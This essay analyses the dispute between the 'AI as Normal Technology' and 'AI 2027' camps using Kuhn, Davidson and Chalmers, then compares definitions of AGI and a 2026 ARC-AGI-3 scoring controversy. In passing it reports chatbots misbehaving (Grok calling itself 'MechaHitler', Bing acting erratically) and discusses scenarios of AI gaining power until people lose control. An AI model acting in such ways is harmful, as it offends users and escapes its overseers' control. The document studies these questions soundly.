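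Kuhn argued that rival camps often disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, and this fits the AI dispute well. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project replies that the military is central to arms races, so an analysis without it cannot dismiss the danger of one. The project also expects a theory of AI's future to provide dates. When it could not get any from Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, it guessed 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification. The followers of Descartes similarly faulted Newton for not explaining what they thought any theory of mechanics should explain.

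Kuhn's claim about words fits "superintelligence" best. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale on which a machine might surpass humans, and the concept needs such a scale to have a meaning. They prefer to talk about capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, whose biology was much the same.

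Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, answers by citing a half-joking 2017 paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

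Here, as with "planet", the argument moves from one disputed word to the next, but the two sides can still discuss the worry without agreeing on the word. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they restate the worry without the disputed word, as AI systems gaining increasing power until people lose control. Alexander notices this and says he is not sure how much the dispute over the word matters.

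Other mismatches are shallower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research neglects the normal technology view. The AI Futures Project calls this false, because papers on bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It adds that the claim could be true only if "AI safety research" were defined as research on catastrophe. Stating whether fairness research counts as safety research would clear this up.

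Kuhn's idea of "different worlds" fits this debate least well. In mid-2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after what Alexander describes as an untested update. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed similar failures, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaving erratically in long conversations that its developers had not anticipated. Both sides blame inadequate testing, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the applications were not highly consequential, while Alexander concludes that the least careful adopters will set the pace. The two sides agree on what happened and disagree about what it is evidence for, whereas Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what gas was in the jar.

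The camps come closest to methodological incommensurability over probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability as grounded if it comes from a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. They say estimates of AI catastrophe have neither basis. They call such a catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense.

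Alexander replies that forecasts of nuclear war are no better grounded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He thinks people should act on their best guess in both cases. He compares the dispute to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and others pointed out that most frightening scenarios never happen.

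The two sides do differ over standards, but Alexander argues by applying Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard to an example they chose. He can do that only because he understands the standard and both sides value consistency. The dispute looks more like the kind Kuhn described in his later work, in which people share values but weigh them differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond that later position in one respect, writing in the essay that the differences in worldview and epistemic practice are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". But they also recommend joint research by people with opposed worldviews, and they report that eight to ten moderated conversations within a year went well, because people find it easier to understand each other when they talk live. Calling the worldviews "mutually contradictory" also concedes that they are at least partly about the same thing, since two claims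 can't contradict each other otherwise. Scheffler made this objection to the strongest form of incommensurability.

### Did Alexander misread them?

In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use Alexander's reply as their main example of how hard it is to communicate across worldviews. One of their complaints is that his key disagreement with them is about recursive self-improvement, which they barely mention because they think the limits that matter lie outside the AI system. As of September 2025, they also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving self-improvement and suspected that the field was unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

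Alexander had already addressed both points. He accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could slow anything else. He also writes that AI companies with superintelligence can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better-designed AI would still face the outside limits, while Alexander thinks a good enough one could get people to remove them. They disagree about the same question, which people can understand without adopting either worldview.

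Part of the argument is a misunderstanding that the two sides can clear up. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, because exponential growth is also continuous. But he adds that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

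Their other complaint is about "human ability". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think such forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the events depend partly on chance. Researchers have since begun to test such predictions.

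Alexander objected that "there is no 'human level' for forecasting, or anything else". People evolved on the African savanna, he wrote, where nothing pushed them to "get exactly the highest Brier score possible in a forecasting contest". This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in the essay, under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology", that people are powerful because of their tools and knowledge. In the guide, they asked whether Alexander thought they meant that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections.

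They also explained that irreducible error is not a fixed number, because it depends on the available data. Suppose the best forecast the polls can justify gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. The forecaster's average score will be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no one can do better with those polls. If better polls justify a 90% forecast, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. In the essay, though, Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the error to the "inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", which sounds like a fixed property of elections, so it is understandable that Alexander read it as a fixed limit.

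Alexander did misread Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. In his savanna paragraph, he argues against the idea that evolution happened to leave humans at the best possible level, which they never claimed. But that paragraph ends a longer argument about talent, tools and training, so they misdescribe his response when they say it focuses on biological limits. He describes how Philip Tetlock's research, begun around 1985, identified unusually good "superforecasters", and how Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that teams of humans with simple tools are the current best. Then he asks why the limit should lie exactly there, when in 1980 they would presumably have placed it at professional pundits.

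So Alexander mostly understood the prediction and disagreed with it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer his question by arguing that massive computation helps much less in forecasting than in chess, so well-trained people with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the data. Neither side offers much evidence about how much such people miss, and Alexander admits in a footnote that humans might already be at the limit.

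The difference in vocabulary still matters for one claim, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which an AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. If those people may use any AI they like, this is close to true by definition, since they can always give the AI's answer. The forecasting prediction avoids the problem because it allows the humans only simple tools.

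### Two worldviews, or a field without a paradigm?

*On different worldviews*, a post by a blogger who admits to leaning towards the normal-technology side, also says that the camps differ "less about concrete predictions, but more about worldview". One camp puts AI at the centre of events, and the other treats it as one part of a world that was always changing. This is a difference of focus, like that between two historians of the same war, one of whom writes about generals and the other about supply trains. It can shape what people study without preventing them from understanding each other.

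According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan described in an interview a fairly near future in which company chiefs could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The writer asks how anyone can call that normal. Readers who take "normal" to mean "modest" will be confused, because Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for a relationship between technology and society that could continue even with very capable machines.

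Others see the dispute as typical of a young and unsettled field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. It reports that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, benchmarks that stay useful, and independent checks on influential models. It concludes that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Even with the same definitions and information, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the text under the authors' direction, and Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on the review.

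Kuhn described such conditions as typical of the pre-paradigm stage of a science. By his account, there were nearly as many views of electricity in the early eighteenth century as important experimenters, who disagreed about which effects were basic. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and gave most of the experimenters a common starting point.

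A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members share no accepted achievement to build on, whereas incommensurability is a relation between two theories. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field may understand one another perfectly and still disagree, because nobody has had a success that convinced the others. But the two conditions can occur together, and Kuhn wrote that the competing schools of young sciences had incommensurable ways of seeing the world.

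The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues finds large disagreements between people who work together and share training, data and definitions. If two closed worldviews caused the disagreement, people within each community would mostly agree, and the large gaps would lie between communities. The finding suggests instead that the field lacks decisive evidence, and that two especially well-articulated views attract most of the attention.

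### Can a worldview be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor say at the outset that their essay has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". This invites the suspicion that their view can't be proved false, because someone who holds it can always answer that a critic has read it through the wrong worldview. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

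Describing the disagreement as one between worldviews also makes it tempting to explain why people believe something instead of answering their arguments. The guide attributes the popularity of the "rapid diffusion" story to AI adoption feeling like a tsunami. On the other side, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the guide's companion essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

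Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that their claims could prove false. They give no probabilities, but they say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Besides the forecasting and persuasion predictions, they expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes work and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. These predictions have no dates or thresholds, which makes them loose by a forecaster's standards, but a hospital system that handed its diagnoses to AI within two years would count against them.

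Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They expect their claims about barriers outside the technology to be tested much more severely once AIs have those capabilities.

Their most useful concession, made in a footnote, is that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This seems to conflict with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux (a question whose answer would change someone's mind) for them. They may mean that it would make them less confident without changing their minds, which is consistent with the footnote. Either way, the concession answers the charge that no evidence could count against their worldview.

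## The case that this is an ordinary disagreement in loose words

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which members of both camps agree. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", signed it with Narayanan and Kapoor. Two groups that could not understand each other would have had trouble writing it, so it is the main evidence for the view that the camps have an ordinary disagreement. On this view, they use some words loosely, but once they agree on definitions, they still disagree about what will slow AI research down, how fast AI will improve, and how well high test scores predict an AI's performance in a job.

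### How the joint statement came about

The statement grew out of a workshop on using AI to do AI research and development (R&D), held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society met privately for a day and a half. Some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. The organisers wanted to explore both views, find indicators of which future was coming, and discuss what governments should do.

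Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft from conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

The authors begin by defining "strong AGI", because people's different uses of the term had caused "substantial confusion". They use it for AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. These systems, which the authors call "humans in the cloud", can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well, but faster and cheaper.

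Using the definition, both sides then accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it will not be one if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

Their reasoning depends on whether people whose tasks AI takes over can move to other tasks. Before strong AGI, they probably can, and whatever AI can't yet do becomes the new bottleneck. Automating part of AI research therefore speeds it up, but not dramatically. Strong AGI, by definition, learns new tasks at least as well as the best people do, so it can also take the tasks that displaced people would have moved to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if this happened within the decade, their view would have "failed", be "no longer useful", or both.

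Someone who is sure that P is false can safely sign a claim of the form "if P, then Q", whatever Q is. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon, so their signature might seem to commit them to very little. But they also accept a reason for the claim, and that reason works only for a system that learns new tasks as well as the best people. They drew the same consequence from the definition as Kokotajlo's side did. If the two sides had meant different things by "strong AGI", they would have signed two different claims in the same words.

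The two sides agree on less than it seems, though, because the claim about the coming decade follows almost directly from the definition. By accepting the claim, they show that they share a meaning but reveal little about what they expect to happen.

### Davidson on why disagreement needs agreement

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives a reason to expect the two sides to understand each other. It argues against the idea that people could have concepts so different that neither side could translate the other. Davidson noted that those who describe such gulfs usually do so in a single language. Kuhn, for instance, was brilliant at explaining what science was like before a revolution in the vocabulary that came after it. The metaphor of different points of view has a similar problem, Davidson argued, because it makes sense only if there is a common system of coordinates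 on which to plot them.

Davidson's main argument is about how anyone comes to understand a speaker. Suppose a listener knows only which sentences the speaker accepts as true. Which ones the speaker accepts depends on what the speaker means by the words and what the speaker believes, and the listener knows neither. The listener therefore has to assume that the speaker is right about most things and work out the meanings from there. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought that nobody could understand other people without it.

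His example uses two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses the word "yawl" differently from the listener. The listener can tell this only because the two of them agree about nearly everything else in the scene.

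People can disagree meaningfully only if they already agree about a great deal, and the joint statement shows that the two sides do. Both think that a model can do well on average and still fail badly at booking a flight, that nobody has solved alignment, and that current AIs should not control critical systems on their own. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI won't come out of a laboratory, a listener who knows this has good reason to check what they mean by "strong AGI" before concluding that they have missed the recent progress.

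Davidson's argument rules out less than defenders of ordinary disagreement might like. He accepted that translation can fail locally, and that people can recognise the failure because the rest of the translation works. His argument therefore leaves room for the local incommensurability that Kuhn described in his later work.

### Chalmers' test: take the word away

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to look for this kind of trouble, starting from an example of William James's. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, then east, then south, then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel are, so once the two meanings are separated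 there is nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bans the word and asks the parties to state their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new dispute is not itself about words, then the original one had some substance. If they can't, it was probably verbal. He makes an exception for words so basic that nobody can state the issue without them. "Good" may be such a word, but "normal" is not.

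Applying the test to the question "Is AI a normal technology?" leaves much of the disagreement in place. The table gives each side's position on five claims that do not use the word "normal", as stated or implied in the joint statement.

| Claim without the word "normal" | "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match expert humans on most existing benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
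| Until strong AGI, people can mostly move to other tasks when AI takes theirs | Yes | Yes |
| Fully automating AI research would make progress accelerate dramatically | Yes | Doubtful; other limits, such as scarce real-world data, could hold it back |
| Strong AGI will probably arrive within about ten years | Yes | No |
| In fifty years, humans will still outperform the best AIs in many jobs | Unlikely | Yes |

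The last three rows describe disagreements about the future, and nobody could settle them by consulting a dictionary.

Chalmers also has a rough rule for deciding whether a new dispute is part of the old one. If the parties came to agree on whether the new claim was true, they should also agree about the old one. The two claims in the joint statement come close to satisfying this rule, although the statement does not mention Chalmers. The old claim is that AI will still be a normal technology in ten years, and the new one is that nobody will have developed and deployed strong AGI by then. If both sides knew the new claim was true, they would agree that AI was still normal, and if they knew it was false, they would agree that it wasn't. The match is slightly loose, since a footnote from the "AI 2027" side says that AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

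Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. The Effective Altruism Forum writer's disagreement with Narayanan mostly disappears once it is clear that Narayanan doesn't use "normal" to mean "modest". But Narayanan's disagreement with Kokotajlo remains after their terms are clarified in the same way.

A dispute can be important even if it is partly about a word. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism", where applying the word to an act can change how people treat it. The word "normal" has some of the same effect, because Narayanan and Kapoor meant their title partly as advice on how to treat AI.

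### Bottlenecks and the distance from test to job

The CSET workshop gives a closer view of the factual dispute. Toner and colleagues report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different mental models of how the automation of AI research would proceed. That sounds like a problem of incommensurability, but the organisers could describe the competing models in a paragraph each:

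- In a productivity explosion, AI makes research perhaps 20% faster at first, then ten times faster, then a hundred, because each gain helps to clear the next obstacle.
- In a fizzle, automation also spreads, but research yields too little for the gains to compound, and capabilities level off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of the work that AI can't do limit the speed of the whole.
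- In an expanding pie, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work and does it 100 times faster. The denominator is 0.1 + 0.009, so research goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed. People who expect a slow future and people who expect a fast one can both accept the formula and disagree about p. The expanding pie is harder to express this way, because the amount of work grows as AI takes over parts of it.

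Participants also disagreed about what happens after AI research is automated. Some thought it obvious that an AI good at AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected AI companies to need costly new data for each new field. Toner and colleagues connect this disagreement to sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and suggest measuring whether it improves as AI research becomes more automated.

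Their report concludes, however, that new data may not decide between the two groups in advance, because each can explain away unwelcome results. When AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit of the technology, and people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools. But the second explanation implies that better tools will fix the problem, so it can be shown to be wrong. The evidence may arrive too late to be useful to governments, which is a serious practical problem but not a failure of understanding.

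The gap between benchmarks and jobs is an even clearer case. SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it and similar tests have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are supposed to. An AI might therefore beat the best humans at SWE-bench without being able to replace software engineers. "AI 2027" accepts that the gap is important but considers it smaller, and treats some benchmarks, such as the research-engineering test RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation. The joint statement says that the disagreement "centers on the magnitude of this gap". The two sides can hardly disagree about the size of the gap without both having some idea of what it is.

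### Counting what experts disagree about

All of this evidence comes from a handful of people who chose to talk to each other. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied a much larger group. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular with AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. From these they extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, together with the premises the speakers gave for them.

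The researchers used language models to sort the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgments. Two models worked independently on each step, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed premises that the speaker had left unsaid, and the models filled these in.

They then paired every optimistic argument about a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For each pair, the models decided whether the two conclusions contradicted each other and, if so, which premises clashed. They marked a clash as a "root" if it did not depend on any other clash. On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%).

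On that topic, claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Koçak and colleagues compared these figures with how often the speakers used each type of premise, since people who mention many facts would probably disagree about many facts. Forecasts were only 10.7% of the premises, so their share of the roots was more than twice their share of the premises. Current facts were 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the roots. On jobs, definitions accounted for almost none of the roots.

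The study's third topic was whether AI companions are good for human relationships. Only 265 of 1,030 pairs (about 26%) contradicted each other, and the speakers often disagreed about what counts as a genuine connection. Disagreements over values and definitions were more common than the mix of premises would predict, although the sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant. This suggests that the method can detect a dispute over meanings when there is one.

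Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted arguments from thirty interview summaries, and both accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. That check did not cover the later step, in which the models classified each pair's disagreement. The study's main example of existential risk gives some reason to worry about that step. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, concludes that the catastrophic risks are "manageable". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about superintelligence, concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models traced the clash mainly to forecasts and to whether people could recover from a failure. But both conclusions can be true, just as airlines can manage the risk of crashes without being able to guarantee there will never be another. Part of this disagreement is about how much safety counts as enough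 control, and the analysis lists no cause of that kind.

So the 4% is probably too low. The method records a clash when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, but some of those clashes can come from speakers using the same word with different meanings. Even if disagreements over definitions were several times as common as the study found, forecasts and causes would still account for most of the disagreement about existential risk.

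### Agreement that is only verbal

The agreement in the joint statement could also be verbal. Chalmers points out that two people may accept the same sentence only because they understand one of its words differently.

The statement itself contains a possible case of the two sides meaning different things by "strong AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor regard any kind of AGI, including the strong kind, as a joint property of a system and its environment, whereas "AI 2027" predicts that AI companies will reach it largely by automating their own research. If in 2030 a company had a model that passed every test of learning and independence the company could devise, but nobody outside had used it, one side might announce that strong AGI exists. The other might answer that nobody can know yet, or that the model isn't strong AGI until it has learned to work in hospitals and law firms. In that case, the agreed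 definition would not have settled which event the two sides were talking about.

The obvious response is to run Chalmers' test again, this time banning "strong AGI". The two sides would still disagree about whether a system trained mostly inside an AI company could do most outside jobs as well as the best people, without years of feedback from doing them. That is also a factual question, close to the one about sample efficiency at the workshop. So the hidden difference doesn't stop the two sides from understanding each other, but they have to examine the assumptions behind the definition to find it.

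Davidson's view does not fully support either party. He held that when other people think differently from us, no general principle can force us to decide that the difference lies in their beliefs rather than their concepts. The question about outside jobs looks factual to an observer who has separated it from the word, but someone who thinks that ability exists only in relation to an environment may think it is a mistake to separate them.

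The wording is ambiguous in two smaller ways. The claim about the coming decade covers strong AGI that somebody has "developed and deployed", but the authors don't say whether a company that uses it only for its own research has deployed it. That case is at the centre of "AI 2027". The authors do agree elsewhere in the statement that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. The five authors set out to fix the meaning of "strong AGI" and mostly succeeded, but the meaning still shifts within their eleven points. At first the term means AI that at least matches top humans. Near the middle, they use it "loosely" for AI more important than any other technology ever developed, and add that other people call this superintelligence, or just AGI.

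## "AGI": one word, several events

The two camps had to define "strong AGI" for their joint statement because people use "AGI" to mean so many things. The common definitions describe different events, and an AI system can meet one while falling far short of another. People still use the word in forecasts, contracts and company announcements as if it named one thing.

### What the main definitions count

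OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a machine that did brilliant mathematics and nothing else would not count.

Small changes to this wording can change what counts as AGI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased it as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Changing "most" to "all" postpones AGI until AI can match humans in every job. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

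Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" replaced a single threshold for AGI with a scale. The scale rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The levels run from Emerging, roughly equal to an unskilled person, through Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. A Competent AGI would at least match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the DeepMind team rated the leading language models of the time as Emerging and thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

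In 2025 thirty-three authors proposed a definition based on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model that divides human cognition into broad domains such as reasoning, knowledge and memory. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten such domains. They adapted human tests for machines and gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. The scores were uneven across domains, high for knowledge and very low for storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones reasonably objects that a test validated on people may not measure the same ability in a machine. For example, a person needs a good memory to repeat a long list of numbers, but a computer program can do it trivially.

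ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition follows François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A machine that needed ten thousand games to learn a card game that a child learns in an afternoon would not be an AGI, however much law and chemistry it already knew.

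| Definition | What it counts | Compared with | A system that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Share of economically valuable work | Workers | A superb mathematician that can do few other jobs |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Performance across many non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | One that beats everybody in ten fields and is below the median in most others |
| Psychometric proposal | Scores across ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | An expert in every subject that forms no lasting memories |
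| ARC Prize | Experience needed to learn something new | Ordinary people | One that excels only at the kinds of task it trained on |

Aguilera Briones writes that the last three are "not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." A cheap system with no lasting memory might do most paid work but fail the psychometric test, while a slow and expensive one might pass every psychometric test without replacing any workers.

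### Choices about value

The definitions differ partly because people disagree about which abilities matter. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that, like "healthy", both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines a thick concept has to decide what to count as good, and the three authors think this is also true of AGI.

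Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, so a machine could meet it while being bad at unpaid work such as looking after an elderly parent. DeepMind's team rejected a purely economic measure for similar reasons, but left out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak instead proposed a physical test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. Some researchers also require a machine to think somewhat as people do, while others care only about the results.

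This explains why there are so many definitions of AGI, and why better evidence alone will not settle which one to use. Once someone has picked a definition, though, claims about AGI are factual. If someone makes the value judgment that a robot's ability to make coffee matters, we can still test whether the robot can do it.

### AGI as a property of the world

Narayanan and Kapoor object to more than how AGI is measured. In May 2025 they published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released o3, a model trained to search the web and use tools while it reasoned, and some commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think this was crazy, but they thought it was more informative about the word than about o3.

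"AGI is not a milestone", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody watching the first test could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use soon changed world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nobody could see AGI arrive, because no particular level of capability has special significance, and they expect its economic effects to take decades.

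They sort the 20 or more definitions in circulation into three families. Some concern a system's internals, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, but researchers can't observe these internals well. Others concern its behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmarks, and these encourage companies to build systems that score well without being useful. The rest, including OpenAI's, concern its effects on the world.

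They consider OpenAI's definition potentially very useful, but say it describes the state of the world and not the AI system itself. In the joint statement, they later called AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. What a coin will buy similarly depends on where and when it is spent. On this view, it is a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

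Their example is a medical researcher. Part of the job is running experiments on people, which society will not let an AI do on its own, so no AI can do the whole job, however capable it becomes.

The example isn't entirely convincing. A surgeon who loses her licence can no longer do her job, but she has not become a worse surgeon. Someone in the fast-takeover camp can say that AGI means a system that *could* do the work if people allowed it, so a legal ban has no bearing on whether one exists. The ban would still affect what the system does to the economy.

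Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that real workplaces are too messy to simulate convincingly, so nobody will know whether AI is even theoretically capable of automating the work until people have deployed it everywhere. This limit on what we can know could exist even if AGI were purely a property of the system. They conclude from this that people can meaningfully decide whether a system was AGI only in retrospect.

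Even a retrospective judgment would be hard, because the work changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over tasks, those tasks become cheaper and people move to others. Suppose AI takes over 60% of today's work, measured by value. Twenty years later those tasks might make up only 20% of the economy, and people might be doing most of the rest. The AI would then pass OpenAI's test if measured against the old economy but fail it if measured against the new one. The same problem arises with machinery, which now does most of the farm work of 1800. Some forecasters avoid it by fixing the list of jobs, asking when AI could automate more than 90% of those that existed in 2025.

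### One model, a yes and a no

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested in the same interview that it was "sort of" here.

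Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience.

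ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. In the Standard harness, a model remembers only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker, and for Astra it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

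| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

(Some reports put the Standard score at 66%, a figure that Chollet gave in a post.)

OpenAI had argued for such changes before Astra's release. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, in which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game with retained reasoning and compression switched on. OpenAI's announcement of the new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in a table that listed Sol at 7.8%, and explained in a footnote that the settings used for Astra better matched real-world use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair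 comparison was Astra's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

If AGI means the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as ordinary people do, Astra has a good claim to be AGI on this evidence. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doing well at them doesn't show that Astra could learn to nurse patients or run a restaurant. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. Both answers rely on the same scores and the same idea of efficiency, but ARC Prize's definition requires the ability to learn every skill a human can.

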